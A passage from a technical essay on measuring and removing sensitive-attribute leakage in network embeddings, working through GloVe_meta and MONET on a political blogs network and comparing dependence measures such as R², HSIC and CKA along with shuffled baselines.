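Much of the evidence for a political divide consists of contacts that did not happen, and GloVe's weighting ignores these missing contacts. *Swivel* (Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this in word embeddings. When two words never co-occur, it penalises the model for predicting more contact than a single co-occurrence would imply. In the paper's word-similarity tests, the largest relative gain over GloVe was on rare words, where the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.386 to 0.483.

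In the extreme case where liberal and conservative blogs never co-occurred, the loss would split into two separate problems, one for each camp. Rotating all the liberal vectors together would not change the loss, so nothing would bring the liberal and conservative vectors into the same region of the space, and a probe could usually tell them apart by position. The reserved dimensions couldn't prevent this, because they learn from the contrast between same-party and cross-party pairs, and there would be no cross-party pairs. A bonus for sharing a party would raise every prediction within a camp equally, so the scalars a_i and b_j could absorb it.

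The problem is milder in the actual blogs, which have some links across parties. But GloVe trains only on pairs that co-occur, so the cross-party pairs in its training data probably make the two groups of blogs look closer than they are. These pairs also tend to have low counts and therefore low weights. In the earlier example, the same-party pair has a count of 20 and the cross-party pair a count of 7.4. With the cutoff of 100 used for words, their weights are 0.30 and 0.14.

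It is less clear how much the missing pairs matter in practice. Brochier and colleagues used embeddings from GloVe and from their variant, which samples missing pairs, to classify nodes in five networks. With half the nodes for training, the variant raised accuracy from 51.2% to 68.2% on a co-author network and from 73.8% to 75.0% on one citation network, but lowered it from 56.8% to 50.9% on another citation network and slightly on the remaining two networks. It matched or beat GloVe on four of the five only when it also discarded rare co-occurrences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing pairs, because the variant also drops GloVe's weighting, and none of the five tasks involved a sensitive attribute.

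The link between missing pairs and leakage is therefore the most speculative of the four explanations. A DeepWalk model with reserved dimensions could test it, because DeepWalk also trains on randomly drawn pairs of nodes and pushes their predicted contact down. Palowitch and Perozzi report no results for such a model. If it leaked much less than GloVe_meta, missing pairs would be a likely cause of GloVe_meta's leakage.

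## The metadata leakage score and other measures of linear dependence

The leakage score of Palowitch and Perozzi, ‖Z^T W‖²_F, adds up the squared dot products of the reserved dimensions with the remaining ones. Here is a network of four blogs with one reserved dimension, z, and two remaining dimensions, w1 and w2:

| Blog | Party | z | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liberal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Liberal | 1 | 1 | −1 |
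| C | Conservative | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | Conservative | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The dot product of z with w1 is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, and with w2 it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The score is 6² + 0² = 36.

A metadata leakage score of 36 means almost nothing on its own, because the score depends on the length of the vectors, the size of the network and the way the labels enter the calculation. Even when the score is zero, the sensitive attribute can be perfectly recoverable from the embeddings.

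### Scale

Multiplying W by 0.1 shrinks every dot product tenfold, so the score falls from 36 to 0.36. The leak is unchanged, because a linear probe with weights ten times as large makes the same predictions. A training method can therefore lower its score just by producing shorter vectors.

### Network size and chance

Suppose W consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². Let the metadata M be one-hot, which means that each node has a 1 in the column for its group and 0 in the others. Each entry of M^T W is then the sum of one dimension over the n_g members of a group, and its expected square is n_g s². Adding up the groups and the *d* dimensions gives

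E‖M^T W‖²_F = n d s²

An embedding with no information about the attribute therefore has a positive score, so a useful comparison needs a random baseline. The random vectors in the blog experiment scored 283, which fits this formula if *s* is about 0.13. With two equal groups and 16 normally distributed dimensions, the standard deviation of random scores is a quarter of their mean, so about one random embedding in twenty would score above 410.

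A real leak makes the score grow with n², so the same leak gives a score about 100 times as high in a network with ten times as many nodes. Scores from networks of different sizes therefore can't be compared.

### Learned reserved dimensions or raw labels

Palowitch and Perozzi compute the score against the learned Z for models that have reserved dimensions and against the raw labels M for models that don't, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. In the four-blog example, one-hot labels give a score of 3² + (−3)² = 18 instead of 36, although W is the same.

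The learned metadata embedding Z is also partly arbitrary, because it equals M(T1 + T2), while the model's predictions depend only on the product T1 T2^T. With one reserved dimension, the weights (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) put liberal blogs at 1.5 and conservative ones at −1.5. The weights (2, −2) and (0.25, −0.25) give the same predictions but put the blogs at ±2.25, which makes the score 2.25 times as high. A lower score for GloVe_meta than for plain GloVe is therefore weak evidence that GloVe_meta's remaining dimensions leak less. Scoring every model against M would be fairer.

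### A zero that hides a perfect leak

Now suppose three of the four blogs are liberal, with *z* = (1, 1, 1, −1) and *w* = (1, 1, 1, 3). The dot product is 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the score is zero. But *w* is 1 for every liberal blog and 3 for the conservative one, so any threshold between 1 and 3 separates the parties perfectly.

The score uses sums, so three liberal blogs at 1 cancel one conservative blog at 3. One-hot labels avoid this because M^T W is zero only if each group's values sum to zero, which gives every group the same mean. For this *w*, the score against one-hot labels is 3² + 3² = 18. However, one-hot labels can cause a false alarm. The vector *w* = (1, 1, 1, 1) carries no information about party, yet it scores 3² + 1² = 10.

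Adding reserved dimensions doesn't help if they are all multiples of one another, so that Z has rank one. A zero score then constrains only one weighted combination of the group sums. If Z is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, a zero score guarantees equal group means only when the groups are the same size. For the political blogs, the matrix T1 T2^T that Palowitch and Perozzi measured is almost exactly rank one, which suggests that the two reserved dimensions act as one. This is fairly harmless there because the two camps are equal in size, but it could matter a great deal in a network where 5% of members have the attribute.

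### Centring

The repair for the last problem is to subtract each column's mean before multiplying. Writing M_c and W_c for the centred matrices, the cross-covariance is

S = M_c^T W_c / (n − 1)

and its squared Frobenius norm replaces the leakage score. For one-hot labels, *LEACE* (2023) proves that the cross-covariance is zero exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. This is also exactly when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The usual loss for logistic regression is convex, so a centred score of zero is a strong statement about ordinary linear probes.

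*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out three limits of making the group means equal. Nonlinear probes may still recover the attribute. The means are equal on the data used to compute them but may differ on new data. And some linear scores can still rank one group above the other. For example, suppose four liberal blogs have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four conservative blogs all have 0. Both means are zero, so logistic regression would output a constant. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight blogs correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75.

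Centring also leaves the score insensitive to small groups. Suppose there are two groups, one containing a share *p* of the nodes, and Δ is the difference between their mean vectors. The squared norm is then approximately 2[p(1 − p)]² ‖Δ‖². For the same Δ, it is about 640 times smaller when one group makes up 1% of the nodes than when the groups are equal in size.

### Removing the effect of scale

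Dividing by the right quantities removes the dependence on scale. One option is R², the share of the variance in the labels that a linear regression on W explains. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a formula that here becomes

R² = ‖Q_W^T M_c‖²_F / ‖M_c‖²_F

where the columns of Q_W are perpendicular, have length one and span the same space as the columns of W_c. Rescaling, rotating or otherwise mixing the dimensions of W reversibly leaves R² unchanged.

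R² also depends on correlations between the dimensions, unlike the leakage score. In the first four-blog example, w1 alone gives an R² of 0.9. Adding w2 raises it to 1 because z = (2w1 − w2)/3, yet w2 contributes nothing to the leakage score. Deleting only the dimensions with large entries in Z^T W is therefore an unreliable way to remove an attribute.

Canonical correlation is more informative when there are three or more groups. It looks for the combination of labels and the combination of dimensions that correlate most strongly, then for the next such pair, and so on. For *k* groups there are at most k − 1 pairs, and their mean squared correlation is

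R²_CCA = ‖Q_M^T Q_W‖²_F / (k − 1)

where Q_M is built from M_c in the same way as Q_W. Suppose 49% of people belong to group 1, 49% to group 2 and 2% to group 3, and that the embedding identifies group 3 perfectly but can't tell the other two apart. R² is only 0.06, because almost all the variance in the labels lies between the two large groups. The first canonical correlation is 1, which reveals the leak. With only two groups there is a single canonical correlation, and its square is R².

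Neither measure removes the effect of chance. If W is independent, normally distributed noise, the expected R² is d/(n − 1). With 16 dimensions, that is 1.4% for 1,107 blogs and 41% for 40 blogs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unchanged by all reversible linear mixing becomes useless once an embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are items. R² is then 1 whether or not the embedding contains the attribute.

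### A baseline from shuffled labels

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a general version of the chance result. For two independent representations with d_x and d_y uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, the expected squared norm of the cross-covariance is d_x d_y/(n − 1). Rather than correct each measure with its own formula, they estimate the chance level by shuffling:

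1. Compute the measure on the real data. Call the result s_obs.
2. Shuffle the rows of M, so that nodes get each other's labels, and compute the measure again. Repeat this K times.
3. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s_obs) / (K + 1).

Shuffling doesn't change the group sizes, the scale of W or its number of dimensions, so the baseline reflects all three. Gröger and colleagues use K = 200 in their synthetic tests, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/201, or about 0.005.

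A p-value doesn't give the size of a leak, so they also define a calibrated score:

s_cal = max((s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

Here s_max is the highest value the measure can take, and τ is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For K = 200, τ is the 191st value when the 200 shuffled scores and s_obs are sorted from low to high. With 1,107 blogs and 16 dimensions, τ for R² would be about 0.024, so an R² of 0.10 would be adjusted to about 0.08. The leakage score has no fixed maximum, so its adjusted value would be s_obs − τ, or zero if this is negative.

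Anyone who reports the highest of many scores, such as the best of 50 layers, has to take the same maximum in every shuffle, because the highest of 50 chance scores is well above their average. Gröger and colleagues show that such corrections can change a conclusion. Linear CKA, a popular similarity measure, seemed to show that vision and language models become more alike as the language models improve. Calibration cut the correlation between the CKA score and the language models' ranking from 0.86 to 0.45.

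Shuffling assumes that the items are exchangeable, and Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. Networks probably need the same care, because linked blogs tend to have the same party and similar vectors. The 1,107 blogs therefore provide less independent evidence than 1,107 unrelated items would, and ordinary shuffling may give p-values that are too low.

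### HSIC: from linear to general dependence

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which can also detect nonlinear dependence. It compares similarities between pairs of items. Let K_ij be the similarity of nodes *i* and *j* in the remaining dimensions, and L_ij their similarity in the reserved dimensions or the labels. The function that computes a similarity is a kernel. The usual estimate is

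HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the matrix that subtracts column means and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC is high when nodes with similar remaining vectors also have similar labels.

The linear kernel is the dot product, so K = WW^T and L = ZZ^T. Substituting these and reordering the product inside the trace gives

tr(WW^T H ZZ^T H) = tr((Z^T H W)(Z^T H W)^T) = ‖Z_c^T W_c‖²_F

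Linear HSIC is therefore the centred leakage score divided by (n − 1)². Like that score, it does not detect nonlinear leakage, and its value depends on scale.

Shkabrii and colleagues show what linear HSIC can guarantee. They consider a linear classifier that uses only the remaining dimensions, and prove that the distance between the average outputs for any two groups is at most

(√2 / p_min) · B · √(K d) · √HSIC

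where p_min is the share of the smallest group, B is the largest weight in the classifier and K is now the number of outputs. The bound also explains why the scale of W means little by itself. Shrinking W tenfold shrinks √HSIC tenfold, but a classifier that produces the same outputs needs weights ten times as large, so the bound stays the same.

A Gaussian kernel gives nodes i and j a similarity of exp(−‖W_i − W_j‖²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the labels also have a suitable kernel, such as 1 for two nodes in the same group and 0 otherwise, the population value of HSIC is zero only when the embedding and the attribute are independent. A population value of zero therefore rules out nonlinear as well as linear leakage.

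In practice, the bandwidth σ determines how much weight HSIC gives to nonlinear leakage. In an earlier example, two dimensions each take the value +1 or −1, and their signs match for liberal blogs and differ for conservative ones. The population HSIC for that example is (1 − e^(−2/σ²))²/8. For a linear leak, where a single dimension is +1 for liberal blogs and −1 for conservative ones, it is (1 − e^(−2/σ²))/4.

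| Bandwidth σ | HSIC, linear leak | HSIC, matching-signs leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 |

The nonlinear leak counts for nearly half as much as the linear one at σ = 1, but only a hundredth as much at σ = 10. This happens because, apart from overall scale, the geometry that a Gaussian kernel gives to the data approaches that of a linear kernel as the bandwidth σ grows. Alvarez (2026) proves this in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. The remaining difference is of order (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the ratio of the largest to the median distance between items, so data with distant outliers need a larger bandwidth before the two kernels agree.

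A very small bandwidth is no better, because unless two nodes have the same vector, each node is similar only to itself and the estimate is the same for every shuffle of the labels. Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance and found that Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. Those experiments compared neural networks with each other and did not look for hidden attributes.

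The estimate also depends on the sample size n. It approaches the population value at a rate of 1/√n, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) describes a further bias of order 1/n, which comes from comparing each item with itself. An unbiased estimator exists, but its value still has to be compared with values from shuffled data, because a sample rarely gives exactly zero even when there is no dependence. K and L also have n² entries each, which makes the standard calculation impractical for a network with millions of nodes.

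Shkabrii and colleagues use Gaussian HSIC as a training penalty and report stable results across a range of bandwidths. A nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute from their remaining dimensions. This is possible because a penalty reduces HSIC without bringing its population value to zero.

Dividing HSIC(K, L) by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)) gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that Gröger and colleagues recalibrated. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the division removes the effect of overall scale, but that stretching some dimensions more than others still changes the result. CKA is therefore a poor measure of leakage. If one dimension is exactly the party label (±1) and another is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10, linear CKA is about 0.01, while R² is 1.

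### The highest correlation along one direction

*SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) proposes a definition of leakage for attributes with a natural order, such as age. An embedding has "structured leakage" at level *r* if position along some direction in the embedding has a correlation with the attribute of at least *r* in absolute value.

Bingham and colleagues test embeddings that never receive the attribute as an input. Their own method, SOMtime, uses a self-organising map, a grid of prototype vectors. Training moves the prototype nearest each item, along with its neighbours on the grid, towards that item, so nearby prototypes end up similar. Every item then gets three coordinates: the two grid coordinates of its nearest prototype and its distance from that prototype. They report the correlation between this distance and the attribute.

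One dataset consists of answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries, with age withheld. The other is a set of 27,024 US census records, with age, income or capital gains withheld. For the census data, they also removed every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3. They compared SOMtime with five standard methods, including principal component analysis (PCA) and autoencoders, using both the best single coordinate and the best direction found by cross-validated regression. These are the rank correlations, with the higher of the two results for the best competing method:

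| Data and withheld attribute | SOMtime | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, age | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Romania, age | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Germany, age | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| China, age | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| United States, age | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Census, age | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Census, income | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Census, capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Bingham and colleagues say that SOMtime's lead is largest for capital gains, where it scores 5.4 times as high as the best competitor. That ratio is based on the regression results, in which the best competitor reached 0.08. A single autoencoder coordinate reached 0.40, nearly matching SOMtime, and its ordinary (Pearson) correlation was slightly higher than SOMtime's, at 0.35 compared with 0.34.

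PCA's score of 0.44 for age is roughly what a linear probe would get from the Canadian answers directly, because PCA with all its components only rotates the answers. SOMtime's much higher score of 0.85 must come from nonlinear structure, since distance from a prototype is a nonlinear function of the answers. But the Canadian map has about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, so the result is worth checking on people who were not used to train the map. Another good check would be to train a flexible model to predict age from the same answers, because it should do at least as well.

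As a measure, the highest correlation along any direction is simply √R², so it needs the same correction for chance. The definition's main contribution is to translate a correlation into a difference between groups. For an attribute with two values, Bingham and colleagues prove that the group means along the leaking direction differ by

|r| σ_v / √(p(1 − p))

where σ_v is the standard deviation along that direction and *p* is the share of one group. A correlation of 0.8 with equal groups means a gap of 1.6 standard deviations. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a correlation of just 0.1 already means a gap of one standard deviation.

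Like R², the definition misses nonlinear leakage. In the matching-signs example, the correlation with party is zero in every direction. The definition also doesn't apply to attributes with three or more unordered categories, such as race, for which canonical correlation is a better choice.

### What a zero means for each measure

The table refers to population values. A zero in a sample is weaker evidence, because the relationship may differ slightly among other items.

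| Measure | A zero means | A zero does not rule out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage score against learned Z | Every reserved dimension is orthogonal to every remaining one | Different group means, especially with unequal groups; nonlinear leakage | Z and a random baseline |
| Leakage score against one-hot M | Every group mean is zero | Nonlinear leakage | Labels and a random baseline |
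| Centred cross-covariance, linear HSIC or linear CKA (one-hot M) | All group means are equal | Nonlinear leakage; a useful threshold on a linear score | Labels and shuffled baseline |
| R² or canonical correlation | All group means are equal | The same as for centred cross-covariance | Labels, many more items than dimensions, and held-out data or shuffling |
| Highest correlation along one direction | No linear trend with the attribute | Nonlinear leakage | A two-valued or ordered attribute, and the same safeguards as R² |
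| Gaussian HSIC | The embedding and the attribute are independent | Nothing in the population, but a small sample can miss a weak leak | Labels, a sensible bandwidth, shuffling, and memory for n² similarities |

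## Political affiliation in a network of blogs

The experiment that gave metadata leakage its name used political blogs that Adamic and Glance collected after the 2004 US presidential election. They started with 759 liberal and 735 conservative blogs, leaving out moderate, independent and libertarian ones. In February 2005, they recorded the links on each blog's front page. They took the party labels from online directories, which occasionally disagreed, or assigned them after reading the blog, and they accepted that about a dozen labels might be wrong.

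Palowitch and Perozzi used a version of this network with 1,107 blogs and 19,034 links, or about 34 links per blog. They ignored the direction of the links. The two camps were equal in size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

### How the experiment worked

Palowitch and Perozzi repeated these steps ten times:

1. Run 80 random walks of length 40 from every blog, and count co-occurrences in windows of size 10.
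2. Train each embedding method for five passes over the data. Every method has 16 ordinary dimensions. GloVe_meta and orthogonal training have two more, reserved for party.
3. Compute the leakage score of the 16 ordinary dimensions.
4. Train classifiers to predict party from the same 16 dimensions, using 10% of the blogs, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. Test them on the other blogs.

The classifiers were a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a nonlinear one with an RBF (Gaussian) kernel. The smallest training set corresponds to an attacker who knows the party of about 110 blogs.

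The comparison included plain GloVe, DeepWalk, random vectors and two earlier ways of reducing bias. The first was adversarial training, adapted from Bose and Hamilton's method for recommender systems. It trains a small neural network to predict party from the GloVe vectors while changing the vectors to make those predictions worse.

The second, FairWalk, changes the random walks. At each step, it chooses with equal probability among the parties represented in a blog's neighbours, then moves to a neighbour from the chosen party. If a blog has nine liberal neighbours and one conservative one, an ordinary walk moves to the conservative blog 10% of the time, and FairWalk 50%.

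### The leakage scores

These are the means and standard deviations over the ten repetitions:

| Method | Protection against leakage | Scored against | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | None | Raw party labels | 6,559 ± 224 |
| Adversarial training | Opposing classifier | Raw party labels | 4,355 ± 383 |
| DeepWalk | None | Raw party labels | 2,684 ± 83 |
| FairWalk | Rebalanced walks | Raw party labels | 2,335 ± 84 |
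| GloVe_meta | Reserved dimensions | Learned reserved dimensions | 2,065 ± 281 |
| Random vectors | No information to leak | Raw party labels | 283 ± 22 |
| Orthogonal training | Reserved dimensions and projection | Learned reserved dimensions | 0.013 ± 0.002 |

The figures come from the 2020 conference paper. The 2019 preprint's figures differ slightly (for example, 6,503 for GloVe and 2,103 for GloVe_meta), but the methods rank in the same order. The preprint did not include FairWalk.

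Reserving dimensions appears to cut the leakage score by about two thirds, from 6,559 to 2,065. But DeepWalk scored only 2,684 without any protection, so a score of two or three thousand does not show that an embedding hides political affiliation well.

As the table shows, the scores for GloVe and GloVe_meta are also calculated differently. The weights that Palowitch and Perozzi report imply that GloVe_meta would score at most about 2,400 against centred party labels. GloVe's 6,559 still comes from uncentred labels, so part of it may reflect an average that both camps share, which carries no information about party. The size of the real reduction is therefore unknown.

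### What the classifiers found

The argument that reserving dimensions fails depends on the linear SVM's accuracy, which Palowitch and Perozzi plotted and described in words but did not tabulate. In the preprint, they wrote that accuracy on GloVe_meta's remaining dimensions is "nearly the same" as on GloVe and DeepWalk. In the conference version, they were slightly more cautious and called it "much closer to the baselines" than accuracy with orthogonal training. With orthogonal training, the linear SVM did no better than it did on random vectors.

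The leakage score can fall a long way while accuracy hardly changes. The score is a sum of squares, so dividing it by 3.2 shrinks the gap between the party averages by a factor of only 1.8. If the blogs in each camp are normally distributed, with averages five standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them classifies 99% of blogs correctly. If the gap shrinks by a factor of 1.8 and the spread stays the same, a halfway threshold still classifies 92% correctly.

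Palowitch and Perozzi also plotted the blogs along the two directions in which their vectors varied most. GloVe separated the parties clearly, GloVe_meta separated them less clearly, and with orthogonal training the parties overlapped. Reserving dimensions therefore seems to remove some party information, but much less than a user who discards those dimensions would expect.

The RBF SVM could exploit nonlinear leakage in all the trained embeddings. Its accuracy was lowest on the embeddings from orthogonal training, which is a little surprising because that method only targets linear leakage. Both classifiers predicted affiliation more accurately from the embeddings produced by adversarial training than from those produced by orthogonal training.

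FairWalk reduced the accuracy of party prediction by only 2% to 5%, whether it supplied the walks for DeepWalk or for GloVe. Palowitch and Perozzi suggest this is because many blogs link only to blogs of their own party. If all of a blog's neighbours are liberal, there is no conservative neighbour for FairWalk to favour, so the walk proceeds as usual.

The numbers of links make this explanation plausible. *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* (2025) describes a version of the network with 1,222 blogs, about a quarter of which have three links or fewer. If each link independently had a 91% chance of staying within the party, a blog with three links would have a 75% chance of having only same-party neighbours, and even a blog with 13 links, the median, would have a 29% chance.

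FairWalk has also had weak results on other networks. *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement* (2024) compared six methods on datasets including Facebook and Google+. FairWalk kept its predictions useful but was less effective at reducing bias.

### How much of the party effect the reserved dimensions learned

Palowitch and Perozzi report the matrix T1 T2^T, which holds the party effect that the reserved dimensions have learned, for both models that have such dimensions. Assuming that M has one column per party, the size of the effect is the difference between the average same-party entry and the average cross-party entry:

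| Model | Same-party entries | Cross-party entries | Difference | Ratio of predicted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe_meta | 0.110 and 0.106 | −0.110 and −0.106 | 0.216 | e^0.216 = 1.24 |
| Orthogonal training | 0.187 and 0.182 | −0.187 and −0.182 | 0.369 | e^0.369 = 1.45 |

GloVe_meta's reserved dimensions therefore make the predicted count for a same-party pair only 1.24 times that for an otherwise identical cross-party pair. In Adamic and Glance's data, by contrast, 91% of links stay within a camp, which is about ten same-party links for every cross-party one.

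Co-occurrence should be less divided than the links themselves, because walks can cross between camps. If each step again has a 91% chance of staying in the same camp, windows reach ten steps in each direction, and a pair *q* steps apart counts 1/*q*, then about 79% of the weighted co-occurrence is within camps, 3.7 times as much as between them. On a log scale, GloVe_meta's reserved dimensions account for a sixth of that ratio. The comparison is rough because GloVe fits a weighted average of logarithms over the pairs that co-occur, and the party contrast in that average could be much smaller.

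Comparing the two models avoids this problem, because Palowitch and Perozzi trained them on the same walks. GloVe_meta's reserved dimensions learned 0.216, 59% of the 0.369 they learned with orthogonal training. If both models fit the contrast between same-party and cross-party pairs equally well, GloVe_meta's other dimensions must have supplied at least the 0.153 difference. Palowitch and Perozzi likewise take the larger entries under orthogonal training as a sign that GloVe_meta's reserved dimensions do not capture all they could about party.

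The amount of walking also makes it less likely that most of the party leak in this experiment comes from GloVe ignoring pairs of blogs that never co-occur. The walks visit blogs about 3.5 million times, and with windows of ten steps in each direction, the average pair co-occurs about 50 times. Many pairs of rarely visited blogs would still be missing from the training data, but most pairs of well-connected blogs probably appear in it.

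### One small and sharply divided network

The ten repetitions varied the walks and the split between training and test blogs, but all used the same network. The small standard deviations are therefore not evidence of how much GloVe_meta would leak on another network.

Political affiliation is also unusually easy to predict in this network. The network is more than 20 years old, has two camps of equal size, and leaves out the moderate and independent blogs that would be hardest to classify. Many other attributes have a much weaker influence on who links to whom, so the remaining dimensions may encode less about them.

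Party is so prominent in this network that it shows up without any training. *Network Signflip Parallel Analysis for Selecting the Embedding Dimension* embeds the blogs using eigenvectors, which are patterns computed from the table of links. The leading eigenvector visibly separates liberal from conservative blogs, but the blogs also form two streaks that correspond to the parties in a plot of the last two eigenvectors. Deleting the leading eigenvector would therefore leave party visible in the last two.

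*k-hop Fairness* (2026) used the blogs to study how the political divide biases predictions of which blogs will link to each other. One of its measures is the demographic parity gap, which in link prediction usually means the difference between the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs. The gap was 0.35 for node2vec, a random-walk method similar to DeepWalk, and 0.20 for a graph convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes. The convolutional network also predicted links better, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.76 for node2vec. The gap does not measure how easily a blog's party can be recovered from its vector.

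A network of political books, even smaller than the blog network, has served the same purpose. Bhatt's *A Debiasing Framework for Graph Neural Networks Using Contrastive Learning* describes 105 books on US politics from around the 2004 election, with 441 links between books that the same customers bought. Like the blog network, it is strongly divided by politics, so it adds little variety.

### Left and right in X's recommender

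The best evidence that the problem extends beyond small test networks comes from the social network X. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) reconstructs the embedding behind X's "Who to follow" suggestions. X has published the system's design but not its vectors, so the researchers recruited 682 volunteers in France, whose browsers recorded more than 2.5 million suggestions between January 2023 and May 2024. The researchers fitted 256-dimensional vectors for 26,509 accounts to these suggestions and to the links between accounts that follow each other. The vectors predicted held-out suggestions with an AUROC of 0.70, so they only roughly approximate X's own.

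For 8,249 of the accounts, the researchers had estimates of left-right position from an existing dataset. They searched the embedding for the direction that correlated most strongly with each attribute:

| Attribute | Highest correlation along one direction |
|---|---|
| Left-right position | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
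| Gender | 0.384 |

Chance can't explain the political result. A correlation of 0.887 means an R² of 0.79, while 256 dimensions of noise would give about 0.03 for this many accounts. A more serious concern is that the left-right estimates come from which members of parliament an account follows, and the embedding also relies heavily on who follows whom, which may explain some of the correlation. That weakens the study as a test of whether an attacker could learn people's private opinions, but X's real system also uses follow links, so it probably encodes the same pattern.

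Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tried to remove political information from the vectors by projecting them onto the 255 dimensions perpendicular to the left-right direction. Because another direction may still correlate with politics, they searched again and repeated the projection until the highest remaining correlation was no longer statistically significant at the 1% level. Suggestions computed from the resulting vectors were more politically diverse, and the suggested accounts posted about much the same topics as before (cosine similarity of 0.948). The procedure targets linear leakage, and the study did not test whether a nonlinear probe could still recover politics.

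Their measurements show why one projection may not be enough. The directions for popularity and left-right position are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value, yet accounts' positions along the two have a rank correlation of 0.40. If only the left-right direction were deleted, an account's position along the popularity direction would still carry some information about its politics. Perpendicular directions do not guarantee uncorrelated values, because the dimensions of an embedding can correlate with each other across accounts.

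### When politics is concentrated in a few dimensions

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022), in *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, looked for a small set of dimensions that captures ideology in text. They used the language model BERT to compute 768-dimensional vectors for political terms as used in different Reddit forums. They rotated the vectors and discarded as many dimensions as they could while still predicting which forums share users. For each year from 2013 to 2019, between 6 and 19 dimensions were enough. The average AUROC on test data was 0.692 with these dimensions and 0.698 with all 768.

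The result shows only that a few dimensions are sufficient to predict the links. Hofmann and colleagues infer from it that most of what BERT encodes is irrelevant to political framing, but the discarded dimensions could contain the same information, just as GloVe_meta's remaining dimensions repeat much of what its reserved ones encode. Checking this would require predicting the links, or the forums' ideology, from the discarded dimensions alone.

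The same question arises for the recommender that Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* They trained it on the websites that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to in their posts. The model assigned 12 non-negative numbers to each user and website, and predicted a user's interest in a website from the dot product. It received no information about anyone's politics, yet two of the 12 dimensions came to track left-right position, one for each side. Training can rotate ordinary embeddings freely, and an attribute seldom lines up so neatly with their individual dimensions. The ban on negative numbers probably explains the difference, because it rules out most rotations.

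Setting the two dimensions to zero moved recommendations towards mainstream centrist media. Accuracy, measured as the share of the model's ten recommendations that matched websites the user had shared, was 0.35 before the change. It fell by between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the users' politics, with the largest loss on the far left. The recommendations also became less politically diverse, whereas removing politics from X's suggestions had made those more diverse. Faverjon and colleagues explain that their users share both partisan and mainstream websites, so weakening the partisan part leaves mostly the mainstream part.

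They did not report whether a classifier could recover political leaning from the other ten dimensions. At least one of those dimensions probably still reveals something about political leaning, because high values in it indicate little hostility to elites. In France, such hostility is common on both the far left and the far right, so this dimension should help distinguish centrists from people at either extreme, even if it has no linear trend from left to right.

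## Keeping the two sets of dimensions orthogonal during training

Palowitch and Perozzi's Metadata-Orthogonal Node Embedding Training (MONET) repairs GloVe_meta by subtracting, at every training step, the part of the remaining dimensions that lines up with the reserved ones. This orthogonal training cut the leakage score on the political blogs to 0.013 and left a linear classifier no better than chance. It works by giving both parties the same average vector, which defeats an ordinary linear probe, but a nonlinear probe may still be able to recover every blog's party.

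### One training step

MONET uses the same loss as GloVe_meta and adds a projection. A training step goes like this:

1. Add X and Y to get the reserved dimensions Z, with one row per node.
2. Compute Q, the left singular vectors of Z. These are columns that are perpendicular to each other, have length one and span the same space as the columns of Z.
3. Replace U with U − Q(Q^T U) and V with V − Q(Q^T V), and compute the loss from these versions.
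4. Project the updates to U and V in the same way before adding them.

Since W = U + V, the remaining dimensions become W − Q(Q^T W). The product Q^T W measures how strongly each remaining dimension lines up with each column of Q, and multiplying it by Q gives the matrix to subtract from W.

Here is the calculation for four blogs, with one reserved dimension z and one remaining dimension w:

| Blog | Party | z | w | Subtract | Result |
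|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liberal | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | Liberal | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | Conservative | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | Conservative | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

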